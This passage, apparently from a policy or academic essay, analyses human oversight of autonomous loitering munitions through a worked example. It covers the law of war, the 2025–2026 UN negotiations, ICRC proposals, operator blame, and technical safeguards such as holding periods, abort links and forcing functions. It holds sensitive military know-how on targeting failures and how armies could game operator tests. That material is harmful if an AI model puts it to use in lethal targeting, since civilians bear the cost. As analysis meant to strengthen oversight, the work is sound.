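- how to judge whether the test conditions resemble those of the mission
- how the search area, the length of the mission, the number of munitions and the intervention window affect what the operator can do
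- which changes, such as a software update or a convoy entering the area, should make them reconsider an approval
- how targets and blame influence whether operators speak up

An examiner could give a commander the classifier's test results and the vehicle count for the search area, then ask how many civilian vehicles the munitions would hit if the operator never intervened. The answer is about 20. Another exercise could pair test results from summer trials with a mission in snow. The commander should say that the number is unknown, and ask for new tests or refuse to launch. Commanders must be able to pass the exam by refusing, or they will learn that they are always expected to launch.

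## Ethical principles and the rules built on them

A commander could pass every exam in that curriculum, know that the mission will probably destroy about 20 civilian vehicles, and launch it anyway. Displays and courses inform people without restricting what they may do. An army or a treaty can set restrictions by turning an ethical principle into a rule. The rule can forbid certain uses of a weapon and specify who may stop an attack without asking a superior and who must answer for the result.

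Rules can ease the three limits without making an operator see better or react faster. They keep weapons out of places where the limits do the most harm, or they require someone to deal with the limits before launch.

### What the law of war asks of an operator

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, already applies to autonomous weapons. Its main principles for attacks are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets them out in detail. The United States and Türkiye, among others, have not joined the treaty, but lawyers widely regard the core of all three principles as binding on every state.

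Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. The operator therefore has to know what an object is, and sometimes what people are using it for at that moment. A farmer's truck becomes a lawful target only if the enemy is using it for a military purpose, such as moving ammunition, and that can change from one trip to the next.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To judge this, the operator has to know who is near the target and how much destroying it would matter to the campaign. Video may show a bus beside an army truck, but not whether the truck is carrying radar parts or laundry. Weighing civilian lives against military gain also takes longer than recognising a vehicle by its shape. A commander can do some of this weighing in advance, for instance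 by deciding how much civilian harm destroying a tank would justify, but that decision helps only if someone notices the civilians near the target.

The principle of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target and limit harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. In the example, the operator understands what the video shows 8 seconds after the nomination, and the duty to cancel applies from then on. But the operator needs another 8 seconds to decide and send the abort, and the charge lands 7 seconds after the operator understands the video. The operator can reasonably argue that stopping the attack was no longer feasible. Whoever chose the 15-second window has a weaker excuse, because planners must also take feasible precautions.

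A commander might try to count the 20 civilian vehicles as incidental harm and weigh them against the 19 military ones. This is hard to defend if each strike is a separate attack, because a munition that hits a farm truck was directed at that truck. It is easier to defend if the whole mission counts as one attack, which is a good reason to resist that reading, as Article 36 did.

At the UN expert group's final session, which ended in September 2026, Singapore's delegate argued that the law judges attackers by the effects they could expect, according to the transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026). Under that standard, a commander whose well-tested classifier fails in an unforeseeable way may have done nothing unlawful. But the commander of the six munitions expects about half of the strikes to hit civilian vehicles and cannot reduce that share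 once the munitions are in flight. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would ban the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and this mission looks very much like what the ban is meant to cover.

### Three jobs for a person

A rule that requires a person to be involved must also establish that person's role. Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three such roles from the main objections to autonomous weapons, and hold that control is meaningful only if people fill all three.

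A *fail-safe actor* stops a faulty weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept, for the sake of argument, that machines might one day make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, but reply that machines would still make some mistakes that a person would easily avoid. In tests designed to fool it, image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

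An *accountability attractor* is someone a court could hold responsible if the weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. After a bizarre and unexpected error, the commander, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon could all plausibly plead ignorance. Some scholars would make the state pay for all damage to civilians, whoever was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that compensation cannot replace the trial of an individual, because it repairs harm without condemning a crime.

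A *moral agency enactor* makes sure that decisions about people's lives, bodies and property come from someone capable of moral judgement. The argument is that killing a person, even an enemy soldier, requires someone to recognise them as a person and make the decision. The philosopher Susanne Burri disagrees, comparing an autonomous weapon to a lion, which shows no disrespect to its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini think her comparison reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate. The comparison also leaves out the people who release the lion, though Burri could fairly answer that they, at least, are moral agents who made a decision.

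The three limits affect these roles differently. The munitions' operator cannot serve as a fail-safe actor because the abort arrives a second too late. The commander, who knew the numbers, could still answer for the mission in court. If nobody can say before launch which vehicles the munitions will attack, it is doubtful that anyone has made a decision about the people inside them.

### Different weapons, different levels of control

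Rules that demand the same control over every weapon tend to be either too loose or too strict. The Dutch government proposed that control at the planning stage could be enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for targets that people have already located, but not for a weapon that looks for its own. Their example is Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours searching for enemy radars. An enemy could move a radar next to a school in that time. But a ban on all autonomy would also prohibit guns that shoot down incoming shells, and hardly anyone objects to those guns.

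They propose instead to match the level of control to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels, which run from a person selecting the target (level 1) to software attacking without further involvement (level 5). Level 1 or 2 would be the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, such as:

- level 4, where a person can veto attacks, for purely defensive weapons that fire only at objects
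- level 3, where a person must approve each attack, for targets that people selected during planning, so that the operator only confirms that nothing has changed
- level 3 for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as parts of the high seas, so that someone can check whether the enemy is surrendering

Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the area and time were so tightly limited that a person was really choosing the target. Searching for targets while circling and using software trained on examples would both be reasons for more control. The six munitions do both among civilian traffic, so they would need level 1 or 2. Both the mission as planned and the version with the "approve" setting would be illegal.

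At least one air force has already treated a weapon this way. An early version of the British Brimstone missile always searched for targets by itself, within an area that someone had marked out. Britain's rules for fighting in Afghanistan did not allow this, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

The default is sensible because, like Wood and Rebera's default against opaque systems, it requires whoever wants less control to justify it. The levels themselves are a weaker safeguard, because a reviewer who picks from a list of targets every 20 seconds is at level 2 even though the software has already selected what goes on the list. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add requirements for training and for displays that people can understand. Their scheme also depends on states agreeing about each exception, which would be hard given that they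 took more than ten years to agree on a working description of the weapons.

### The Red Cross's recommendations

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended new binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The rules would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use of all other autonomous weapons. Armies could use them only where there were no civilians or civilian objects, for example, and people would have to be able to supervise them effectively and intervene in time. The six munitions would meet neither requirement.

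Amoroso and Tamburrini see a gap in the Red Cross's version, because it allows a weapon that neither ban covers unless some limit applies. Their own default would forbid such a weapon until states agreed otherwise. The Red Cross's version is easier to negotiate because it allows these weapons by default.

In August 2026, the ICRC again defended the ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. It also expects that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them. It wants to restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus, by contrast, may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but not when it is carrying commuters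 again in the afternoon.

This would prevent one kind of mistake, in which a real target stops being one before the weapon strikes. It would not stop a classifier from mistaking a combine harvester for a tank, which is partly why there are also the bans and the limits on where the weapons can be used.

### When the operator takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can end up absorbing the blame when those systems fail, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest person takes the blame even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

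One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the staff. The officer blamed for the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 may have been in a similar position.

The munitions' operator is an ideal crumple zone. An investigator would find a working abort button, a recording that plainly shows the farmer's truck, and an abort that came too late. The finding "operator failed to intervene in time" would be true, but it would draw attention away from whoever set the window at 15 seconds and whoever launched the mission knowing about the 20 civilian vehicles.

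A well-meant rule can make this worse. Under the December 2025 draft, nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, so an army cannot blame the software. But if the rule only requires that some person be responsible, an army can comply by assigning a lieutenant to watch the screen. In March 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That seems right for operators. Responsibility should go to the people who could have changed the outcome, and for the munitions these are mostly the designers and the commander.

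### Three official texts

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its main requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that "appropriate" is flexible, and that judgement need not mean controlling the weapon by hand. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Defences against sudden or massed attacks can be exempt from this approval if a person supervises them and they don't select people as targets.

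The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of voluntary commitments that the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed it. It covers all military AI, including decision-support systems.

The UN expert group's draft covers only autonomous weapons. The table compares its December 2025 version with the two American-led texts.

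| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Political Declaration (November 2023) | UN draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels" of it | People use AI with appropriate care, within a responsible human chain of command | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", including limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements |
| Training | Operators and commanders learn what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions | People who use AI or approve its use learn its capabilities and limitations | Operators and the chain of command get guidance, training and instructions |
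| Automation bias | Relies on training and an interface that trained operators readily understand | Training should reduce the risk | States should prevent and reduce it "as much as possible" |

The directive is the narrowest of the three but has the most force, because Pentagon staff must follow it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, writing about the 2012 version, praised its separate rules for different kinds of weapon but noted that high-ranking officials could override them. The UN draft proposes the most extensive limits, though they are mostly worded as things states "should" do. None of the three specifies how many seconds an operator needs, how many weapons one person may supervise or how much automation bias is acceptable.

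### The argument over control in Geneva

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the expert group's chair asked in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and attacks targets. Delegates were still arguing about this at the final session, partly over word order. The draft called for "human judgement and control", and the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead.

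Israel's delegate supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that someone must control the weapon continuously. The delegate said people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, plan a mission or activate the weapon. Britain's delegate argued that control by people is only one of the controls an army may need, and that the important thing is to keep human judgement where the law requires it. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one, since the text made clear that people exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that allowing "indirect" control could reduce human involvement to a remote formality.

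The group also discussed whether people should be able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates. Singapore objected that nobody could do this in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. The objection is sound for air defence but not for the munitions, where the time to act is short mostly because someone chose to make it short. A single rule that a missile defence gun can satisfy will also permit a hurried attack on parked trucks, which is a good argument for setting different levels of control.

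The ICRC's delegate took a middle position, arguing that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but that users must control its effects in each attack. The delegate insisted that all of the draft's measures were necessary for that, and that states should not choose only some of them.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had urged states to keep those measures, which included limits on scale, time and area, a guarantee that only a person can change a weapon's targets and mission, and a way to deactivate it.

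The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, but some delegations were dissatisfied with the text. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission. The American delegate praised the agreement on control and human judgement but said that the group had needed more time on other questions. Türkiye had already stated its view that the references to control create no new legal standard, according to another United Nations transcript.

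### The November 2026 conference

The report then went to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which the group meets. All 128 member states have to agree on any decision. According to Reuters (2026), the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words.

Jurist reports that the states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework after drafting it.

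The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. In September, its delegate had asked for more detailed work on how existing law applies to these weapons and for states to share how they comply with it. Russia accepts that human control matters but thinks each state should choose its own methods. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. Reuters also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules.

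European governments took different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among seven states that led the push for a binding protocol. Austria argued that without one, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument but would combine it with political commitments. France was willing to negotiate one, or to accept a weaker mandate that everyone could support. Britain emphasised staying within the convention and preserving consensus.

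Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The campaign called the outcome a diluted mandate, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, told Reuters that delay puts civilians at risk. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step after more than ten years of talks. One diplomat from a country that wants new laws found it "disappointing" but thought it could have been much worse.

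Opponents of a treaty are right that the existing rules on distinction and precautions already count heavily against the munitions' mission, and that no new protocol is needed to condemn it. They can also argue that a treaty without the main military powers would leave out many of the weapons that matter most. But existing law doesn't settle how much time, information or training an operator needs before an army can count that person as a safeguard. States could agree on these requirements voluntarily, though any of them could drop the agreement when it became inconvenient. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel landmines, if they were willing to start without the countries that object.

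### Could an inspector check it?

A common objection to principles like these is that they produce paperwork. The December 2025 draft tells states to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". An army could claim to comply by adding a training slide that warns operators not to trust the software too much, and an inspector would have no grounds to object.

Suppose the rule instead required operators to pass a test before supervising a given version of the weapon. An examiner from outside the unit would show the operator 200 target nominations at the pace of a real mission, half of them false. To pass, the operator would have to stop at least 80 of the 100 false ones in time and let at least 80 of the 100 true ones go ahead. The examiner would also show similar images without the software's label, to find out how well the operator recognises vehicles unaided.

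For the original munitions, this test would take a little over three hours and is realistic, since about half of their nominations are false. An operator who could identify 80% of vehicles by eye and always acted on doubt would just about pass, given enough time. If the same operator gave in to the label as often as Holbrook's students gave in to the robot, they would stop only about 33 of the 100 false nominations. An inspector could record the difference between 80 and 33 as a measure of automation bias.

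But an operator who needs 16 seconds would stop none of them in a 15-second window. A rule aimed at automation bias would therefore also reveal the lack of time, and the army would have to lengthen the window, find a faster way to work or not deploy the munitions.

Operators are harder to test with the improved classifier because it makes so few false nominations. Showing one operator 100 of them at the real rate would take about 67 hours, and a short exam packed with errors would make operators too suspicious. The examiner could divide those hours among 20 operators, but would then learn how well the unit performs, not how well each person does. The operators might also fail because they sensibly trust the classifier. If they did, the army could still use the classifier's record to argue for the weapon, but it could no longer cite the operators as a protection against the classifier's mistakes.

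An army could cheat by testing with yellow school buses or by sending only its best operators, so the inspector has to choose the images and the operators. It is also unclear who the inspector would be. The December draft leaves investigations to each state's "internal mechanisms", while Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty to include verification. Few armies would show foreigners how to fool their classifiers. A national testing office independent of the weapon's buyers is more realistic, though its findings would probably stay secret.

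The objection therefore applies to the clause as drafted but not to principles in general, at least where they concern something measurable, such as how many errors an operator catches. The role of moral agent is much harder to inspect. An examiner can confirm that a person made the decision and had a minute to think about it, but not that they used the minute to think about the people in the truck.

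## Technical limits built into the weapon and its controls

If an inspector finds that an operator has too little time to oversee the weapon, someone has to change the weapon. Engineers can make it wait longer before it attacks, keep it inside a smaller area, or make it stop when it loses contact with the operator. These limits still apply when the operator is tired or the commander is in a hurry.

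*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by a Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross, sorts control measures into the same three groups as UNIDIR's later list (the weapon, its surroundings, and human interaction during use). It argues that armies need to combine all three, because in most situations a human supervisor can't be the only safeguard. NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, published in December 2025, identifies 17 possible methods of control and stresses that none works everywhere, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*.

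A measure matters to the operator of the six munitions only if it changes the situation a weapon is sent into, the time available to stop it, or the operator's own judgement of a target.

### Limits on area, time, targets and attacks

An autonomous weapon responds to its surroundings, so its users don't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Boulanin and colleagues call this uncertainty the core problem. Restricting the situations in which the weapon is used leaves the commander less to predict, so it mainly eases the epistemic limit.

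A smaller search area reduces the share of wrong nominations only if it contains relatively few civilian vehicles. If the commander halves the area and the vehicles are evenly spread, the munitions hit about 10 civilian vehicles instead of 20, but half of their nominations are still wrong. Suppose instead that one corner holds 15 of the 20 military vehicles and only 100 civilian ones. If the commander limits the search to that corner, the munitions would make about 14 true nominations and 2 false ones. They would miss the five military vehicles elsewhere, and the commander has to be right about where the vehicles are. The munitions also need an accurate position fix to stay inside the area, and an enemy can interfere with satellite navigation.

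A shorter mission leaves less time for vehicles to drive in and out of the area. But if the munitions have to search the whole area in 10 minutes instead of 40, they will nominate a target about every 15 seconds. The operator needs 14 seconds to review each one, so they would be busy more than 90% of the time. Unless the area shrinks too, shortening the mission eases the epistemic limit but worsens the temporal one.

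Allowing the munitions to attack only tanks would spare most farm trucks, but it would also spare every army lorry, and the classifier would still have to recognise a tank. A no-strike list avoids the classifier by marking places such as schools and hospitals on the weapon's map. The list depends on an accurate map, and one as old as the Minab target file would have shown a naval base where the school stood.

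A cap on the number of attacks is the crudest of these limits, but it works even when nobody knows anything about the targets. Suppose snow raises the classifier's error rate on civilian vehicles from 2% to 20%. The munitions would then make 196 false nominations, but with a cap of ten attacks they could hit at most ten civilian vehicles. McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* treats human intervention as a way of managing risks, including "runaway failure" when nobody can step in, and a cap limits how many attacks such a failure can cause. In normal conditions, however, about 14 of the 19 military vehicles that the munitions would otherwise have hit would escape because of the cap.

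Engineers can also program conditions that end the mission, such as a limit on nominations. The commander expects about ten nominations in ten minutes, but in the snow the munitions would make 20 in the first four. A limit of 20 in any ten-minute period would end the mission at that point, even if no one knew which nominations were false. It would not end the mission if the classifier overlooked real targets and nominated the same number of farm trucks instead.

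Armies can change the weapon's surroundings as well as the weapon itself. They already use exclusion zones, fences and warning signs with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air defences. Boulanin and colleagues expect such measures to be difficult in populated areas, and signs meant for civilians also alert the enemy.

Schraagen (2024) argues that machines only ever have "bounded autonomy", which makes meaningful human control over military systems possible. That seems right as long as the commander can predict what is inside the bounds. A tight boundary around a busy market would not help much, because the commander could not predict who would be there.

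### A longer wait before each attack

A holding period, which is a minimum time between a nomination and the attack, eases the temporal limit. If engineers lengthened the munitions' window from 15 seconds to 60, an operator who needs 16 seconds for each nomination could get to it up to 44 seconds late, and hardly any nominations would have to wait longer than that. An operator who identifies 80% of vehicles correctly by eye and acts on every doubt would then stop about 16 of the 20 attacks on civilian vehicles, compared with none when the window is 15 seconds.

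This is probably the best trade-off among the technical measures, but the operator would also spare about 4 military vehicles by mistake. A lorry doing 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in a minute, so some targets would reach a wood or a tunnel. Each munition would also use fuel following its target instead of searching.

With a longer wait, the operator's decision can go out of date. An operator might let an attack proceed after 14 seconds, and a bus might pull up after 50, so the operator has to look again just before the strike. The waiting period also has to be hard to change. If a commander can cut it back to 15 seconds in the middle of a battle, the longer wait won't protect civilians when troops are under time pressure.

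Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* shows how a buyer could write this into a contract. It reproduces sample requirements from the research group behind the NATO report. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and the system, predict what the system will do, decide, and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with its own measurable figure. For the munitions, 15 seconds is plainly too short, and 16 would leave no room for a slow moment or a second nomination. The requirement is useful because someone has to choose a figure and defend it, but a careless buyer could still choose a bad one.

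### When the abort link is jammed

An abort link carries the operator's abort command to the munition. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. Engineers can add a second radio on another frequency and have the munition and control station exchange short signals every second, so that each quickly detects when the other's signals stop arriving. The signals have to travel in both directions because an operator who still has live video may otherwise press the abort button and not realise that the command never arrived.

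Pressing the abort button should take as little effort as possible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. The controls should therefore not show an "Are you sure?" screen after the operator presses "abort". Any confirmation step should come before an attack.

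Boardman and McNeish note that an enemy or the weather may cut communications altogether. The munition then has to follow a default that someone chose in advance:

| When contact is lost, the munition | Military cost | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| keeps attacking | none at first | nobody can stop the false nominations |
| circles without attacking | jamming disarms it | it runs out of fuel before contact returns |
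| flies to a set area | the mission may be over | an enemy misleads its navigation |
| destroys itself | the munition | debris falls on whatever is below |

If an enemy jams the link for 8 of the 40 minutes, munitions that keep attacking will hit about 4 civilian vehicles that nobody had a chance to save, while munitions that hold their fire will let about 4 military vehicles escape. A commander might well accept those escapes for one mission, but an enemy who learns that jamming works will jam the link every time. One compromise is to let a munition finish an attack that the operator has already confirmed but not start a new one. This keeps some of the military value, at the risk that the scene has changed since the operator last saw it.

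The safe default when contact is lost depends on the weapon. A ship's gun that stopped firing whenever it lost contact with its crew would leave the ship defenceless against missiles. Any default also fails if the weapon doesn't detect that it has lost contact, for instance because an enemy is replaying recorded signals from the control station. The signals therefore have to be hard to forge.

### Alerts and second sensors

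An uncertainty alert marks or blocks nominations that are more likely than usual to be wrong. It is meant to ease the epistemic limit, but it fails when the classifier is wrong but reports high confidence, as the US Air Force's targeting program did. An alert is more trustworthy if it uses information from outside the classifier, such as falling snow or an untested camera angle. But snow affects every nomination, so the alert may stay on for the whole mission, and an operator who sees it beside every truck will soon stop reading it.

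A second sensor can do more because it provides new evidence. Suppose the munitions attack only when a separate radar check also classifies the vehicle as military, and that it passes 90% of military vehicles and 10% of civilian ones. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, about 17 true nominations and 2 false ones remain. The operator also has half as many nominations to judge.

The benefit depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If half of the civilian vehicles that fool the camera also fool the radar, about 10 false nominations remain instead of 2. Shared mistakes could easily happen if engineers train both systems at the same few sites, or if the enemy builds decoys that fool both sensors. A second sensor also adds weight and cost, and a radar emits signals that can reveal the munition's location.

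### Making the operator answer first

Other measures are meant to make operators think before the software's answer can influence them. That influence can be large even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

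Researchers call a design that interrupts this kind of deference a cognitive forcing function. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them online with 199 people. For each picture of a meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

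When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, the results were:

| | Followed the AI | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing recovered some, but less than half, of the accuracy that people lost to the bad advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study can't show that answering first is better than just waiting. Telling people how confident the AI was worked no better than a plain explanation. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing designs, 56% with explanations and 42% without AI. People also tended to do worse on the questions the AI got wrong when they trusted and liked the system more, so an army shouldn't choose a design by asking operators which one they prefer.

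Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking about a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, though users in a separate study found it more helpful. Asking both questions may have been worse than asking one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

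People who give their own answer first can still abandon it, as Holbrook's students often did when the robot disagreed. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, when pathologists changed their assessments to agree with the AI, they went from right to wrong in 38 of 67 cases.

For the munitions, hiding the classifier's label from the operator would not help, because the operator sees only vehicles that the classifier has called military. To get an independent first opinion, the system would have to mix in vehicles that the classifier considers civilian. Adding one such vehicle for each nomination would double the operator's work, from about 23% of the operator's time to 47%, but the answers would also show how well the operator can identify vehicles that day.

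The system could then lock the operator's first answer, so that an attack goes ahead only if the operator and the classifier independently identify the vehicle as military. With enough time for the operator to decide, the munitions would hit about 4 civilian vehicles, compared with about 13 if the operator could still defer to the label as readily as Holbrook's students deferred to the robot. But locking also prevents the operator from learning from the classifier when it is right, and with the improved classifier, most of the vehicles spared by locking would be military. Locking therefore suits a weapon whose nominations are often wrong.

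Operators should also be able to answer "unsure", in which case the munition would hold its fire. They should get that option before they see any label. In one experiment with 876 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), showing people an AI's advice lowered the share of answers in which they suspended judgement by 33 percentage points. Raising the stakes did not restore their willingness to do so.

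### Confirmation steps and workload caps

A confirmation step asks the operator to approve an attack a second time. It takes perhaps a second or two and should catch slips such as pressing the wrong button. It does little to correct a mistaken belief, since an operator who thinks the truck is military will still think so a second later. Confirming also becomes a habit. With the improved classifier, "yes" is the right answer about 19 times in 20, so the operator may start to press it without checking the picture. A question that changes with the picture, such as "What is on the back of the truck?", is harder to answer without looking, but takes longer.

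A workload cap limits how many nominations reach one operator. Suppose the system passes on at most two a minute, and the holding period for each begins only when the operator can see it. In normal conditions, few nominations would wait long. In the snow, when more than five arrive every minute, most would queue, and the munitions would have to circle until the operator was free. The cap protects the operator's time and attention, but real targets leave while their nominations wait, and an enemy could use inflatable trucks to fill the queue.

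Estimates of how many people a system needs vary widely. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads (the equipment they carry) plus one safety officer. If each munition counts as one vehicle with one payload, the six munitions would need 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 people. The simplest fan-out formula gave a limit of 27 munitions per person. Neither figure accounts for the 15-second deadline, so an army would do better to set its cap by testing operators. Thirteen people would also get in each other's way unless the work was divided among them, and Murphy and Burke warn that too many people make coordination inefficient.

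Too little work is also a problem, and a cap does not solve it. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the commander in charge described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Testing the weapon and its operator together

Each part of a system can pass its own test while the whole system fails. A munition tested alone might abort within two seconds on all 300 commands, and an operator at a desk with no time limit might identify 80% of vehicles. In a combined test with a 15-second window, the same operator might still stop no attacks.

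A medical example shows how much an operator can change software's results. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound software. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, and its advice did not make the operators' recommendations more accurate. Five patients are very few, and the munitions' operator doesn't aim the camera. But the review's advice to record the person's first decision, the software's output and the final decision applies to both ultrasound and munitions. An army could then count how often operators abandoned a correct answer because of the software's output and how often they corrected a wrong one.

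It takes many trials to establish that failures are rare. The 3/*n* rule used earlier comes from the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the system fails with probability *p* each time. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A system that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore get through 300 trials without a failure less than one time in twenty, which is what it means to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If one failure occurs, the army needs about 470 trials in total to support the same claim.

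Good systems will also often fail the test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The army will be tempted to repeat the test, but a system with a 1% failure rate has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The testers therefore have to report every attempt.

Engineers can manage 300 trials of a mechanical function, such as jamming a munition's link and checking that it holds its fire every time. When the operator and munitions are tested together, each trial is a false nomination that the operator should stop. The original munitions produce 300 of these in about 10 hours, but the improved ones would take about 200 hours. Most operators would fail long before the 300th trial, since someone who is right about 80% of vehicles will probably miss at least one of the first five false nominations.

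These numbers apply only to the conditions of the test. The army needs 3,000 trials to make the same claim separately for ten combinations of terrain and weather, and it may have to repeat them all if the classifier is retrained. Boardman and McNeish expect that armies will have to reassess human control quickly in the field as conditions change, and that this will be difficult. An army that can't run the trials in time can still program the munitions not to attack in untested conditions, if the munitions can detect those conditions.

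## What the four remedies would have to achieve together

An army could adopt all four remedies and still have operators who stop few wrong attacks. None of the remedies eases all three limits in every case, and each can make at least one limit worse.

| | Epistemic limit | Cognitive limit | Temporal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Helps, if explanations are faithful | Helps some people reject wrong advice, but makes others accept more of it | Often makes worse, because reading takes time |
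| Education | Helps a little | Helps, if it includes practice with failures | Helps if practice makes operators faster, makes worse if they check more |
| Ethical principles | Helps the commander by ruling out some missions, does nothing for what the operator knows | Does nothing directly, makes worse if operators fear blame | Does nothing, unless a rule sets a minimum time |
| Technical measures | Helps, with a second sensor or a well-chosen search area | Helps if the operator answers first, makes worse if fewer errors make operators careless | Helps with a longer wait, makes worse if a shorter mission crowds nominations together |

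The evidence is stronger for some of these entries than for others. Controlled experiments support practice with failures, at least for students, while the entries for ethical principles mostly follow from what the rules require. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that both training and confidence scores have had inconsistent benefits. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found both good and bad effects among 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty.

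### Where one remedy undoes another

The operator has to read an explanation for it to help them recognise the farmer's truck, and reading uses up some of the 15 seconds. Making the munitions wait 20 seconds longer makes up for that time, but some targets will escape and the munitions will have less time to search. For 39 nominations, the extra waiting takes about 13 of the 240 minutes that the six munitions spend in the air between them, or a little over 5%. The delay seems a small drawback when the targets are parked trucks, but it would be a much larger one with rocket launchers that drive off after firing.

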